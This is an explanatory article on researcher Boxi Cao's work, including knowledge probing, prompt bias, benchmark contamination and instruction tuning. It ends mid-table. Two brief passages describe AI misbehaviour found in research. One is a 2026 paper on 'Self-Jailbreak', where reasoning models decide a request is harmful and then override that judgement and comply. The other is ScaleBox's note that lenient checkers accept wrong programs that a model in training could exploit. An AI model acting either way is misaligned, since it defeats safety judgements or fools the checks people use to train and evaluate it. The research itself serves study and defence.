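# Boxi Cao: Research on Knowledge and Alignment in Language Models

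## Who is Boxi Cao, and where is the research done?

Boxi Cao (曹博希) is a researcher in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. Cao works in Beijing at the Chinese Information Processing Laboratory, which is part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Software. Most of Cao's papers are about language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In 2021 and 2022, Cao and co-authors tested whether these models contain factual knowledge or only appear to. They then studied how further training affects that knowledge, and in 2024 they surveyed ways to align models with little human labelling. There are no known interviews with Cao or personal essays by Cao, so Cao's public views appear only in co-authored papers.

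### Basic concepts

A language model is a neural network trained to predict missing or next words in text. After "The capital of France is", a good model assigns a high probability to "Paris". Developers build a model in stages, starting with pretraining on a very large body of general text. After pretraining, the model continues text fluently but is awkward to use, and may respond to a question by writing more questions.

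Post-training is the training after pretraining that shapes how a model behaves. One common form is instruction tuning, in which developers collect pairs of instructions and good responses, such as a request to summarise a letter and a summary of it, and train the model to produce the responses. In reinforcement learning, another form, the model produces its own responses, a person or a program scores them, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely.

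A prompt is the text given to a model to get an answer. It can be a question, a half-finished sentence or several pages of instructions. Small changes in wording can change the answer.

Alignment means making a model behave as people intend. When writers on AI safety use the word, they are often worried that a capable system might pursue aims its makers never wanted. Cao and twelve co-authors, in their 2024 survey, use it for post-training in general, a much wider field that includes plenty of work meant only to make a model more useful.

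### Education and the laboratory

Cao studied computer science and technology at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications from 2015 to 2019. In September 2019, Cao began a doctorate at the Institute of Software under Xianpei Han and Le Sun. Cao was formally enrolled in the School of Computer Science and Technology at the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences.

Those two institutions are both part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a national research organisation made up of many institutes. The institutes employ the researchers and run the projects, while the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences enrols the students and awards the degrees. A doctorate can therefore be credited to either institution. For example, the university's staff page for Cao's colleague Hongyu Lin credits Lin's 2020 doctorate to the institute in the biography and to the university in the list of degrees.

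The Institute of Software, Chinese Academy of Sciences studies much besides language. Recent theses there deal with security flaws in compiled programs and the use of theorem proving to verify systems. The laboratory is the institute's group for language research. "Chinese information processing" is an older name for computing with Chinese text, and the group has long had ties to the national society of that name. The society used the institute's postal address and e-mail domain when *CIPS-SIGHAN Joint Conference on Chinese Language Processing* (Sun and Chen, 2010) presented the papers of a Beijing meeting.

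The laboratory now works on a wide range of topics, and little of its recent work is specific to Chinese. Hongyu Lin's author page in the ACL Anthology, a free archive run by the Association for Computational Linguistics, lists recent work on software that searches the web or prepares slides, tests of role-playing chatbots, and several studies of post-training.

### Collaborators

Cao has worked with the same senior colleagues throughout. The Anthology's author page *Boxi Cao* lists 18 papers as of December 2026, and Han, Lin and Sun are co-authors of all of them. Yaojie Lu is a co-author of nine, including all seven from 2025 and 2026. These counts leave out journal articles and preprints, such as the 2024 alignment survey and a survey of knowledge in language models, which are both listed on the *Boxi Cao* page of the bibliography database dblp. Co-authorship is also little guide to who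 did what, since senior members of a laboratory are commonly named as co-authors on most of what their students write.

Han and Sun are professors. Both have published with Lin since 2017, largely on information extraction, which means turning text into structured records of people, events and relations. Lin is an associate researcher by special appointment, roughly equivalent to an associate professor, and works on large language models, information extraction and language understanding that draws on stored knowledge. Lu has also worked on information extraction, and was first author of a 2021 paper with Lin on extracting events from text. Lu's 2026 papers list the laboratory as Lu's affiliation. Lu is the corresponding author on some of them, meaning the person who is responsible for the paper and has often supervised it.

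That background may help explain Cao's early subject. The group had spent years building records of facts from text, so it had an obvious interest in whether a language model could replace them.

Companies have regularly taken part in the research. Staff from Tencent's WeChat co-wrote Cao's 2021 paper on factual knowledge, and Alibaba researchers co-wrote the 2024 survey. More recent papers involve Ant Group, the Chinese financial technology company. *All Languages Matter* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2026) has three authors from its online bank, MYbank. *The Meta-Agent Challenge* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a test of whether AI agents can build other agents, has four from Ant Group itself, and its first author, Xinyu Lu, did the work during an internship there. Funds linked to WeChat and to the search company Baidu have also supported Lin's projects.

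### Papers from 2026

Cao was first author of five of the Anthology papers, all published between 2021 and 2024. Since then Cao has been a later author, usually on projects that students lead, and the papers have focused more on checking what models produce.

*ScaleBox* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that runs and checks programs written by language models. Cao is one of three authors with equal credit. Checks like these provide the rewards for reinforcement learning. The model writes a program, the system runs it on test inputs, and the model gets a reward if the program passes. The usual method requires the program's output to match a stored answer exactly, which can reject correct programs when a problem has several right answers or allows a small rounding error.

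The team used a language model to sort 34,757 Python problems and found that 14.57% were of this kind. On those problems, the exact-match test rejected 59.01% of the solutions known to be correct. ScaleBox instead uses a language model to write a small checking program for each such problem. The team trained Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model, on 1,200 problems whose reference solutions had failed the exact-match test. When trained with the new checkers, the model solved 33.15% of the tasks in one version of LiveCodeBench, a standard programming test, compared with 27.24% when trained without them.

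Those 1,200 problems suited the method unusually well. On the full training set of 26,000 problems, the gain was about one percentage point on that version of the test and two on a newer one. The checkers also accept some wrong programs, which a model in training could learn to exploit. In a trial on 27 hard competition problems, they accepted between 11.5% and 15.8% of wrong programs, depending on which language model wrote the programs.

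*ReasoningLens* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for helping people inspect a model's reasoning, rather than for training models. Reasoning models write out their intermediate steps before they answer, sometimes at a length that nobody will read. The tool splits this record into short units, draws them as a tree that separates changes of strategy from routine calculation, and uses language models to look for mistakes. The researchers tested it on 130 records in which GPT-5.4 had planted errors of known types, after checking each record by hand. Using the best of five models, the tool caught 88.3% of the planted cases of overthinking, meaning needless repetition, but only 48.2% of the logical errors, which a reader would most want to know about. Errors that arise naturally may be harder to spot than planted ones.

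Wang and Mo's paper with MYbank is about systems that search documents in many languages before answering a question. In their setup, a search model fetched 50 passages from Wikipedia in 13 languages, and a second model, the reranker, chose five for the language model to read. With one widely used reranker, well over half of the chosen passages were in English or the language of the question.

To find out how much this hurt the answers, Wang and colleagues had the language model answer from each language's passages separately and kept the best answer. The average score, which measures how much of the correct answer's text appears in the model's answer, rose from 48.9 to 63.6 for one of the two models they tried. They used the correct answer to pick the best one, so 63.6 is an upper bound that no real system should be expected to reach. Still, the 50 passages included useful ones that the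 reranker was passing over. To fix this, the researchers retrain the reranker on passages that have led to good answers, whatever their language.

Cao is also fifth of nine authors on a 2026 safety paper. Its abstract on the Anthology page *Boxi Cao* describes reasoning models that recognise a request as harmful, then override that judgement in later steps and comply. The authors call this "Self-Jailbreak", and they train models to correct the steps where it happens.

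### Present role

Cao's exact position is uncertain. As of January 2026, Cao's homepage still read "Ph.D. Candidate", but its latest news was from August 2024, so the page may be out of date.

The papers suggest that Cao's student status has changed. From 2021 to 2024, Cao listed both the laboratory and the university as affiliations, as students there do. In the four papers from April to June 2026 named above, including ScaleBox and the agent test, Cao lists only the laboratory. The e-mail address on the homepage has "boxi2020", in the style of the institute's students, whose addresses usually end in a year. The 2026 papers have "caoboxi" instead. Cao is also a corresponding author of two of these papers, jointly with Lin for ReasoningLens.

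None of this settles whether Cao is a student or on staff. Han and Sun are professors and still list the university next to the laboratory in the paper with MYbank, so affiliations do not reliably distinguish staff from students. Xin Zheng, who shares first authorship with Cao on ScaleBox, lists only the laboratory but has an address ending in 2020. Cao's profile on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, *Boxi Cao*, shows membership of the laboratory's group but no job title. Web searches turn up neither a thesis nor a staff page.

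In mid-2026 Cao was working at the laboratory and had a senior part in some of its projects. The most likely explanation is that Cao had completed a doctorate and taken a research post there, but the record does not establish this.

### Recognition

Cao's student honours include a 2022 award from the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences for the top 1% of students. Cao's best-known prize is the Area Chair Award that "Spiral of Silence" won at the 2024 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, one of the main conferences in the field. Xiaoyang Chen was the paper's first author, and Cao was the sixth of eight.

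The paper is about what happens to search as machine-written text fills the web. Chen and the other authors simulated a loop in which a language model answers questions with the help of a search engine, and its answers join the pool of documents that later searches draw on. Searches consistently ranked text from language models above text by people, so human writing gradually dropped out of view. The authors warn that accurate information could disappear too when the machine-written text is wrong. The simulation was built around question answering, and the live web may behave differently.

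## Do language models know facts or guess them?

A knowledge base is a database of facts, often in the form of triples such as (Dante, born in, Florence). Building one from text usually takes several specialised programs and a lot of human labelling. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) suggested that language models might serve as knowledge bases instead, since they seemed to have already learned many facts in pretraining. The best model in their tests was BERT-large, a masked language model, which is trained to fill in hidden words in a sentence.

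### The LAMA test

Petroni and colleagues built LAMA, a set of fill-in-the-blank questions that test a model's knowledge. This kind of testing is called knowledge probing. Cao's first paper on the subject uses the birthplace of Steve Jobs as an example. The fact is a triple with a subject (Steve Jobs), a relation (place of birth) and an object (California). Each relation has a hand-written template, such as "[X] was born in [Y]". The tester fills in the subject, hides the object and gives the model "Steve Jobs was born in [MASK]". BERT assigns a probability to every word that could fill the gap, and its answer is correct if "California" has the highest probability. The share of questions a model gets right is its precision at 1, or P@1.

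Most later studies use the part of LAMA that comes from Wikidata, a free online database. This part has about 34,000 facts covering 41 relations. BERT-large reached a P@1 of 32.3%, close to the 33.8% of a conventional system that was given sentences stating the facts. The authors concluded that language models might one day replace knowledge bases built from text.

Even a program that always gave the most common answer for each relation would have scored 22%. The researchers warned that BERT might have learned only which words tend to occur together. But they had tried only one wording per relation, so they argued that the scores were a lower bound on what the models knew.

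### Evenly spread answers

Cao was the first of eight authors on *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* (Cao, Lin et al., 2021), which checked whether BERT-large was recalling facts or making good guesses. Guessing works well on LAMA because some answers are far more common than others. For example, Antarctica is the answer to 72% of its questions about which continent a place is on (Wiland, Ploner and Akbik, 2024, *BEAR*).

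Cao and colleagues therefore built a second test, WIKI-UNI, with the same 41 relations but evenly spread answers. They grouped Wikidata facts by answer and found the median group size for each relation. They dropped the smaller groups and cut the larger ones down to the median, which left about 70,000 facts. A model that had stored the facts would give much more varied answers on WIKI-UNI than on LAMA, but BERT's were only slightly more varied.

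| Average across relations | LAMA | WIKI-UNI |
|---|---|---|
| Cases covered by the five most common true answers | 48.03% | 7.78% |
| Cases covered by BERT's five most common predictions | 57.93% | 52.18% |
| P@1 | 30.36% | 16.47% |

The fall in P@1 is weak evidence by itself, because the two tests contain different facts and those in WIKI-UNI may be harder. The predictions are better evidence, because BERT still often gave the same few answers even when they were rarely right.

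However, BERT was not only guessing. On WIKI-UNI, always giving the most common answer would score 1.7%, so BERT must have got much of its 16.5% from the subjects in the prompts. Some of that contribution may be knowledge, and some may come from clues such as an Italian-sounding name.

To find the source of the guesses, the authors also hid the subject, leaving BERT with only the wording of prompts such as "[MASK] was born in [MASK]". They compared its answers with those it gave on WIKI-UNI when the subject was included. In more than half of the relations, the correlation was above 0.6, where 1 would be a perfect match. The authors call this "guided guessing" because the wording makes some answers likely and the subject moderately influences the choice.

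### Prompts that fit the test

Other researchers had been looking for prompts that raised LAMA scores. Hand-written prompts gave a P@1 of 30.36%, prompts mined from text 39.49%, and prompts found by automatic search 40.36%. Cao and colleagues argued that the higher-scoring prompts merely fitted LAMA's answers.

They used KL divergence to compare the distribution of answers that each prompt produced without a subject with the distribution of true answers in LAMA. KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. It was 12.27 for the hand-written prompts, 10.40 for the mined ones and 10.27 for the searched ones.

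Three averages are weak evidence, but some individual prompts are hard to explain any other way. For where someone worked, the prompt "x was born in y" scored 40.25%, while "x used to work in y" scored only 11.01%. For citizenship, P@1 rose from 0 with "x is y citizen" to 43.58% with "x returned to y". *Factual Probing Is [MASK]* (2021) lists a search program's citizenship prompt that includes the words "badminton pieces internationally representing".

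### Adding examples and context

People can also help a model by showing it solved examples, such as "Obama was born in Hawaii", before the question. With ten examples, BERT's P@1 on LAMA rose from 30.36% to 36.23%. Cao and colleagues found that the examples mostly helped BERT give the right type of answer, such as a city or a country, but hardly helped it pick the correct answer within that type. When they ranked the correct answer only against candidates of its own type, the examples raised its rank in 33% of cases, lowered it in 31% and left it unchanged in the rest.

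This also explains the score of zero for citizenship, which was largely due to the prompt. "x is y citizen" is not grammatical English, and BERT seldom completed it with a country. Adding examples raised the share of answers of the right type by 84 points and P@1 by 43.

The authors also tried adding a paragraph from a retrieved document. When the paragraph contained the answer, P@1 rose from 34.83% to 64.13%. When it did not, P@1 fell by 2.11 points. P@1 still rose when the authors hid the answer within the paragraph, mainly where BERT could work out the hidden word from the rest of the text. With the answer hidden, the gain was much smaller for RoBERTa-large, a similar model, whose overall P@1 rose only from 23.65% to 24.44%.

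A model can use an answer that appears in its input, which is useful in a search assistant. However, a score obtained with such help does not measure what the model has stored.

### How wording changes the ranking of models

The 2021 experiments covered only masked language models and left generative models such as GPT-2 to future work. *Can Prompt Probe Pretrained Language Models?* (2022), which Cao wrote as first author with Lin and three colleagues, partly filled that gap by testing GPT-2 and BART alongside BERT and RoBERTa. The team wanted to know when a higher score means a better model.

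They drew the problem as a causal diagram, with arrows from causes to effects. A model and a prompt produce answers, and the answers produce a score. The diagram also contains "backdoor paths", which link the model to the score for reasons other than its ability. For example, common habits of language shape both a model's training text and the prompts that testers write, so a model whose training text happens to resemble the prompt has an unfair advantage. The authors identified three biases that arise from backdoor paths.

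Prompt preference bias comes from the wording of the question. On the relation "languages spoken", BERT-large scored from 3.90% to 65.44% and BART-large from 0.22% to 71.94% with prompts that meant the same thing. Changing the prompts also changed the models' ranking on almost 97% of relations.

Instance verbalization bias means that a model's answer depends on the name used for the subject. BERT answered Washington when asked for the capital of "the U.S.", but Chicago when asked for the capital of "America". When tested with up to five names for each subject, all four models kept the same answer in fewer than 40% of cases on average.

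Sample disparity bias comes from differences in training text. BERT's training text includes Wikipedia, unlike GPT-2's, and LAMA's facts come from Wikidata, which overlaps heavily with Wikipedia. The researchers further trained both models on 99,000 Wikipedia sentences linked to LAMA. The gap between BERT-large and GPT2-medium shrank from 16.5 points to 9.4, so a large part of BERT's lead had come from its training on Wikipedia.

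Their remedy is a standard tool of causal inference, the backdoor adjustment:

P(E | do(M = m), R = r) = Σₚ Σₓ P(p, x) · P(E | m, r, p, x)

E is the model's performance, M is the model under test, and m is a particular model, such as BERT-large. R is the relation, and r is a particular one, such as place of birth. "do(M = m)" means that the tester sets the model to m and cuts its links to outside influences. The letter p stands for a prompt and x for a test item with a particular choice of names. P(p, x) is the probability of that combination, and the last term is the probability of each level of performance when the tester uses that combination. The two Σ signs mean summing over all prompts and all items.

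In practice, this means testing the model with many wordings and names and taking a weighted average. If only the best and worst prompts for "languages spoken" existed and both were equally likely, BERT-large would score about 35%. The authors assumed that all wordings are equally likely, though in real use they surely are not. Different weights could change the ranking.

To test averaging as a remedy, they ranked eight models 1,000 times, using 20 relations each time. With randomly chosen prompts and names, the most common complete ranking appeared in 5.5% of runs. Averaging raised this to 68.5%. LAMA's original prompts, which may be the fairer comparison, gave 25.5%.

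Averages are usually steadier than single measurements, but a stable ranking can be wrong. The facts still came from LAMA, so a model trained on Wikipedia would keep its advantage. The authors said they were not offering a universally correct test.

### How other researchers responded

Later researchers largely accepted the criticism. *Can Language Models be Biomedical Knowledge Bases?* (2021) adopts prompt bias as a measure for medical facts, and *Context Variance Evaluation of Pretrained Language Models for Prompt-based Biomedical Knowledge Probing* (2022) tries to reduce all three biases from the causal diagram. *Take Care of Your Prompt Bias!* (2024) uses WIKI-UNI as its balanced test. *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* (2024) presents a test that words each relation in many ways, so that no single prompt decides the result.

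Wiland and colleagues agreed that LAMA's answers were too unevenly distributed, but they also faulted WIKI-UNI because seven of its 41 relations supply more than half of its facts. Their test, BEAR, balances both the answers and the relations. It puts each possible answer into a full sentence and checks whether the model assigns the highest probability to the true sentence. This works for generative models as well as masked ones. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) uses BEAR, partly for its balanced answers.

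Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, studied how words appearing together in BERT's training text affected its predictions. A model might say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, for instance, because the two names often share a sentence. They estimated that such links between subject and answer drove 18.5% of BERT-base's predictions, while links between the prompt's wording and the answer drove 12.4%. If so, the subject was a stronger source of shortcuts than the prompt, which Cao's 2021 paper emphasised. The estimates assume that the researchers' causal diagram leaves out no important common cause.

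### From blanks to multiple choice

By 2024 most tests of knowledge used multiple-choice questions. Test questions often end up in training data, a problem known as contamination, so a model could do well because it had already seen them. Cao returned to testing in *StructEval* (Cao, Ren and colleagues, 2024), after a 2023 paper on false facts in training. He was the first of seven authors, two of them from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

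StructEval replaces each question with a group of related ones, on the theory that a model that has memorised an answer will fail the others. A language model first identifies what the question tests, such as varieties of apple. It then uses Wikipedia articles to write new questions at six levels of difficulty from Bloom's taxonomy, a teachers' scheme that runs from remembering to creating. Further questions, based on Wikidata, cover the concepts needed to understand the original. This expanded 13,100 questions from MMLU, a broad exam-style test, to 168,900. People checked samples from three tests expanded this way and found that 94.5% to 98% of the questions had correct answers.

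Deliberately training LLaMA-2-13B on the original test questions raised its MMLU score from 59.27% to 90.98%, but raised its score on the StructEval version by only 0.79 points. Paraphrasing the questions offered little protection, as the score on the paraphrased test still rose by 27.85 points. StructEval's own questions could also leak, so the paper proposes to keep generating new ones.

They also ranked 13 models 10,000 times, each time using 15 randomly selected subjects. The most common complete ranking appeared in 1.24% of runs with the original MMLU and 33.17% with StructEval. Some of that gain may come from StructEval having about 13 times as many questions.

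In *Does Question Really Matter?*, Cao, Pan and colleagues (2026) gave 17 open models only the answer options from six multiple-choice tests and told them to pick the correct one. Random guessing among four options would score 25%. Qwen2-72B scored 48.8% on MMLU. InternLM-2.5-7B scored 74.9% on HellaSwag, where the task is to choose a sensible continuation of a text, compared with 89.2% when it could see the question.

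One explanation is that models might favour certain positions, such as option A, but shuffling the options made almost no difference. Another is that they might favour answers that are popular in general. To test this, the researchers kept each correct answer and replaced the wrong ones. Qwen2-72B's score fell to 35.3%, still above chance, which suggests that popularity explains only part of the effect.

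The remaining explanation was contamination. Training LLaMA-2-7B on questions from 15 MMLU subjects raised its options-only score from 30.8% to 63.1% on those subjects and from 27.7% to 36.5% on 15 others.

The experiment shows that contamination can produce the effect, but not that it is the main cause in released models, whose training data the authors could not inspect. Replacing the wrong options also removes legitimate clues, since four related options can reveal what the question was. The smaller rise on the other 15 subjects suggests that the model also learned something more general.

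The researchers turned the finding into a detector called OPD. It shuffles the options four times and flags a question if the model picks the right answer at least twice without seeing the question. In a trial with 5,000 leaked questions and 5,000 clean ones, 76% of the questions it flagged had leaked, and it caught 85% of the leaks. But the leaked questions came from HellaSwag and the clean ones from MMLU, so differences between the two tests may have made them easier to tell apart.

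Removing the flagged questions from HellaSwag lowered the average score by 22.77 points. The largest models generally stayed near the top, which suggests that their lead was not just due to leaks. The study left out chat models because they may refuse to answer when there is no question. In *Choices Speak Louder than Questions*, Cho et al. (2026) also found that superficial features of the options can influence the usual scoring methods, and they proposed a score that isolates the effect of the question.

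### Recall in newer models

Models have improved enormously since BERT, but the wording of a question still affects their answers. Takayama, Ohagi and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evaluating the Effect of Question Wording Variations on Answer Consistency* that developers need to account for biases caused by how questions are phrased.

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) examined whether a wrong answer means that a model lacks a fact or merely fails to retrieve it. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A fact counted as stored if the model could usually supply it after reading the original article up to where the fact appears. It counted as known only if the model could usually answer four questions about it. Two questions followed the original direction, such as where Oasis first played, and two reversed it, such as which band first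 played at a certain club.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but failed to recall 25% to 33% of them without first writing out some reasoning. Reasoning let models recall 40% to 65% of the stored facts that they could not recall directly. The leading models had stored nearly as many obscure facts as popular ones, but were much worse at recalling the obscure ones.

These results support the argument of Petroni and colleagues that a single prompt can understate what a model knows. They do not refute the 2021 criticism of LAMA that lopsided answers could inflate scores. The size of the recall gap also depends on the definitions. A fact counted as stored if the model passed at least one of two tests, but as known only if it answered all four questions correctly, so some gap was likely.

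## Does further training teach a model new facts?

In 2021, Cao and colleagues found that BERT's answers were often guesses based on the wording of the question. They then began to study how models acquire facts in training and how later training affects those facts. Their papers from 2023 to 2025 suggest that a model can learn new facts if they appear in its training data often enough and in enough different wordings. Instruction tuning seems to work mainly by helping a model use knowledge it already has. That result connects Cao's early work on knowledge with the later work on alignment.

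### The knowledge life cycle

*The Life Cycle of Knowledge in Big Language Models* (Cao, Lin and colleagues, 2023) is a survey of research on how language models learn, store and use knowledge. It divides the subject into five stages:

- Acquisition: a model learns facts from ordinary text or from a database.
- Representation: its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, store the facts.
- Probing: researchers test which facts it has stored, as they do with LAMA.
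- Editing: they correct or delete a fact, for example after a country elects a new president.
- Application: people use the stored facts, either by asking the model directly or by training it further for another task.

Cao and the three co-authors argued that researchers had concentrated on a few of these stages. Many had tested finished models, but few had asked why a model picks up facts from plain text. In the studies that existed, RoBERTa learned about language quickly but about the world slowly, and longer pretraining did not always add to the knowledge of another model, ALBERT. A later survey, *Knowledge Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2024), names Cao's survey as the most similar earlier one, but concentrates on the mechanisms in each stage.

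### Training on false facts

Several teams had tried to improve language models by injecting facts, which means giving the models extra training designed to teach those facts. The models often did better on other tasks afterwards. Many researchers attributed the improvement to the facts, though the models also differed in other ways, such as the kind of text they had been trained on.

In *Does the Correctness of Factual Knowledge Matter* (2023), joint first authors Cao and Qiaoyu Tang and their colleagues checked this explanation by making most of the facts false. They replaced the names of people, places and organisations in two ways. One kept the type the same, so that "Tim Cook is the CEO of Apple" became "Bill Gates is the CEO of Apple". The other changed the type, giving "Microsoft is the CEO of Apple".

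The team altered 93.08% of 14.5 million Wikipedia paragraphs and pretrained a new copy of BERT from scratch on the resulting corpus. Two other models, ERNIE and K-Adapter, take facts from Wikidata, and the team altered 90.76% of ERNIE's training examples and 84.32% of K-Adapter's. They tried only one replacement rate per model. They then trained every version on a range of other tasks and averaged the scores over five runs.

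| BERT's score | True facts | Same-type swaps | Different-type swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA (recalling facts) | 28.18 | 11.62 | 10.34 |
| ACE2005 (finding relations in a text) | 72.93 | 73.12 | 73.86 |
| Natural Questions (answering questions) | 50.36 | 50.38 | 50.34 |
| FEVER (checking claims) | 88.58 | 88.40 | 88.23 |
| GLUE (understanding language) | 80.26 | 80.07 | 80.18 |

The false facts clearly affected what BERT had stored, since its LAMA score fell by more than half, but its scores on the other tasks barely changed. Its GLUE score fell by 0.19 points with same-type swaps, less than the typical variation of 0.33 between runs. ERNIE's LAMA score fell from 29.21 to between 25 and 26, and most of its task scores also stayed about the same, as did K-Adapter's.

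The one exception was FewRel, a test of recognising how two names in a sentence are related. ERNIE's score fell from 88.41 to 86.88 with same-type swaps and to 85.15 with the other swaps. The authors attributed the drops to an overlap between FewRel and ERNIE's source of facts.

If true facts had caused the earlier gains, false ones should have removed much of the benefit. They did not, so the gains probably came from something else, which the experiment does not identify. Five runs could also miss a small effect. In several of the tasks, such as finding names in a sentence, the answer is in the input, so stored facts can contribute little. The LAMA scores make clear that this result is no reason to think false training text is harmless when people ask a model factual questions directly.

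An independent paper, *Revisiting the Knowledge Injection Frameworks* (2023), also concluded that most existing injection methods were flawed, and compared them to adding noise.

### How pretraining affects forgetting

A neural network that learns one thing after another often loses what it learned earlier, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Pretrained language models seem to avoid this, since they retain facts from huge amounts of text. In *Retentive or Forgetful?*, Cao, Tang and colleagues (2023) investigated how these models retain knowledge.

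They collected 10,000 facts for each of 23 relations, such as birthplace or manufacturer, and wrote each fact in five ways. They trained a model on one relation at a time and tested its memory after each. After all 23, they started again.

Without pretraining, BERT's score on a relation often fell to zero once training moved to the next one, and going through the relations again hardly helped. A pretrained BERT also forgot at first, but with repetition it came to retain all the relations at once. GPT-2 with and without pretraining differed in the same way.

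To see when this ability appears, the team pretrained another BERT for 1.5 million steps and tested copies saved along the way. By step 80,000, about 5% of the way through, the model could already build up lasting memories, and longer pretraining let it remember more.

Even the pretrained model had sudden lapses. After training on continents, for example, it could answer "Europe" when asked for Isaac Newton's citizenship. After training on the next relation, it answered with countries again, so it had not lost the earlier knowledge.

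The relation for continents caused 39 of the 81 lapses that the team counted. It has only seven possible answers, compared with an average of about 408, and the authors blamed this lack of variety. When they mixed up to eight relations in each round of training, lapses became rarer and milder. But variety cannot be the whole explanation, because the relation for an item's country has 139 possible answers and caused 26 lapses, while the relation for languages spoken has only 75 and caused none.

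All of these models were small by later standards. The authors expected larger ones to behave the same way but did not test them.

### What instruction tuning changes

Developers have used instruction tuning to teach models specialist knowledge, such as medicine or law, as well as how to answer questions. The same examples contain both new facts and demonstrations of how to respond, so it is hard to tell which causes an improvement.

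In *Learning or Self-aligning?*, Ren, Cao and colleagues (2024) found a way to separate them. Cao was the second of nine authors, after Mengjie Ren. Four of the others worked at Meituan, a Chinese delivery company.

The researchers took multiple-choice questions in medicine, history, engineering and law. Before any tuning, they showed a model five solved examples and recorded its answer to each question. They counted an answer as part of the model's knowledge if the model gave it a probability above 50%. They then built three training sets of equal size, which differed in how their answers related to that knowledge.

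Suppose the question is which country was first to let women vote in national elections, and the options are Britain, Finland, New Zealand and Norway. The correct answer is New Zealand.

| Training set | Model's answer before tuning | Answer in the training set |
|---|---|---|
| Harmonious | New Zealand | New Zealand |
| Incompatible | Finland | New Zealand |
| Self-aligning | Finland | Finland |

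The harmonious set requires the model to learn only how to respond, while the incompatible set also requires it to learn a new fact. The self-aligning set consists entirely of wrong answers that the model would have given anyway. Every answer came with an explanation, and the team added an equal amount of general instruction data to each set.

They tuned LLaMA-2 in three sizes and Mistral-7B, using between 534 and 2,518 of the subject questions for each version. None of the test questions were in the training sets. The table shows how many percentage points higher the models scored with the other two sets than with the incompatible one, averaged over models and subjects.

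| Test questions | Harmonious | Self-aligning |
|---|---|---|
| Same source as the training questions | +11.27 | +5.25 |
| MMLU, same subject | +14.58 | +9.78 |
| MMLU, other subjects | +14.57 | +6.97 |

In 45 of 48 comparisons, training the model on wrong answers it already gave worked better than training it on right answers that differed from its own.

In a further experiment, the team supplied the missing fact along with the question. In the example, the prompt would include the fact that New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893, and the model would learn to choose New Zealand without having to memorise anything. Three models trained this way on the incompatible questions averaged 42.79%, compared with 35.59% without the added facts.

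The incompatible data clearly did harm, but the reason is less certain. The harmonious questions were probably easier, since the model could already answer them. The self-aligning comparison avoids that problem by using the same questions as the incompatible set, but the model itself wrote the explanations for its wrong answers, while the explanations for the right answers came from GPT-3.5 or the medical dataset. A model may adapt more easily to text in its own style.

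The incompatible set contained only questions on which the model's confident first choice was wrong, so training on it may also have pushed the model away from its first choice even when that choice was right.

Every test question was new, so the scores measure whether training on unfamiliar facts made a model better at exams in general, but not whether it learned those particular facts.

### Keeping existing knowledge intact

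When Ren and colleagues mixed the self-aligning and incompatible sets in different proportions, the best scores usually came from a mixture rather than from training only on the model's own answers. The ideal proportion varied by model and subject. These results suggest that agreement with a model's existing knowledge is not all that matters.

The researchers found that how much tuning had changed a model was a better guide to its score. For example, a model might rank New Zealand first and Finland second before tuning, and reverse them afterwards. The researchers compared such rankings across 96 tuned models and checked whether those that had changed less scored higher. After allowing for the original model's accuracy, they found a correlation of 0.78 to 0.82 for Mistral-7B and 0.56 to 0.87 for LLaMA-2-13B. For LLaMA-2-7B it was 0.19 to 0.27, too weak to distinguish from chance.

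The authors concluded that good instruction tuning leaves a model's knowledge unchanged and helps the model express it, a process they call self-aligning. The correlations are consistent with that view but cannot show that preserving knowledge caused the higher scores.

One of their measurements also fits the theory poorly. They used KL divergence to measure how far each tuned model's answer probabilities had moved from the original's. For LLaMA-2-7B, the divergence was 0.93 after self-aligning training and 0.51 after incompatible training. The self-aligning version moved further, yet it scored better on average. They suggest that training only on answers that match the model's own makes it too certain of them.

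Independent work supports the practical lesson. *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (2024) compares training on the better-known half of a set of facts with training on the lesser-known half. Training on the better-known half gave scores 7% higher on MMLU, and 6% and 4% higher on PopQA and EntityQuestions, two tests of factual recall. *Self-Memory Alignment* (2025) uses short factual questions to train models to draw more precisely on what they learned in pretraining.

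If Ren and colleagues are right, the source of the training examples doesn't need to know more than the model being trained. They saw this as support for using weaker models to train stronger ones. Cao's 2024 alignment survey covers the broader question of how alignment works.

### Hidden or lost knowledge

After instruction tuning, a model sometimes does worse on tasks it could handle before, a decline known as the alignment tax. Chunkang Zhang, Cao and eight co-authors studied this decline in *Pattern Shifting or Knowledge Losing?* (2024). They further trained tuned models on text resembling the pretraining data. They reasoned that if the old performance returned, tuning had changed only the text patterns the model was adapted to, and the model still had its knowledge.

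They found two stages, which they call pseudo forgetting and actual forgetting. Models returned to their original performance after the retraining only in the first stage.

Suppose a model could answer a question about New Zealand before tuning but not afterwards. If retraining on ordinary text restored the answer, the fact had probably been hidden. But the retraining text might have mentioned New Zealand and taught the model the fact again.

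### Facts that a model can use

Continued pretraining, or further training on ordinary text, is another way to add facts. In *Memorizing is Not Enough*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2025), with Cao as third of ten authors, used it to teach LLaMA-3-8B about invented people and places, such as "FrankTown". They avoided instruction tuning because earlier research suggested that it could lead models to make things up.

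The paper distinguishes four levels of learning. A model has memorised a fact if it can complete the sentence it learned from, and it can retrieve the fact if it can answer questions worded differently from that sentence. At the third level, the model reasons with several new facts, for example to work out which country someone's spouse belongs to and whether another place has more people. At the fourth, association, it combines new facts with ones it already had.

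The researchers trained the model on each new fact 20 times, varying the form. For the reasoning test, they put three solved examples with written-out reasoning in the prompt.

| Training text | Completing the sentence | Answering reworded questions | Three-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same sentence, repeated | 97.7% | 19.0% | 4.3% |
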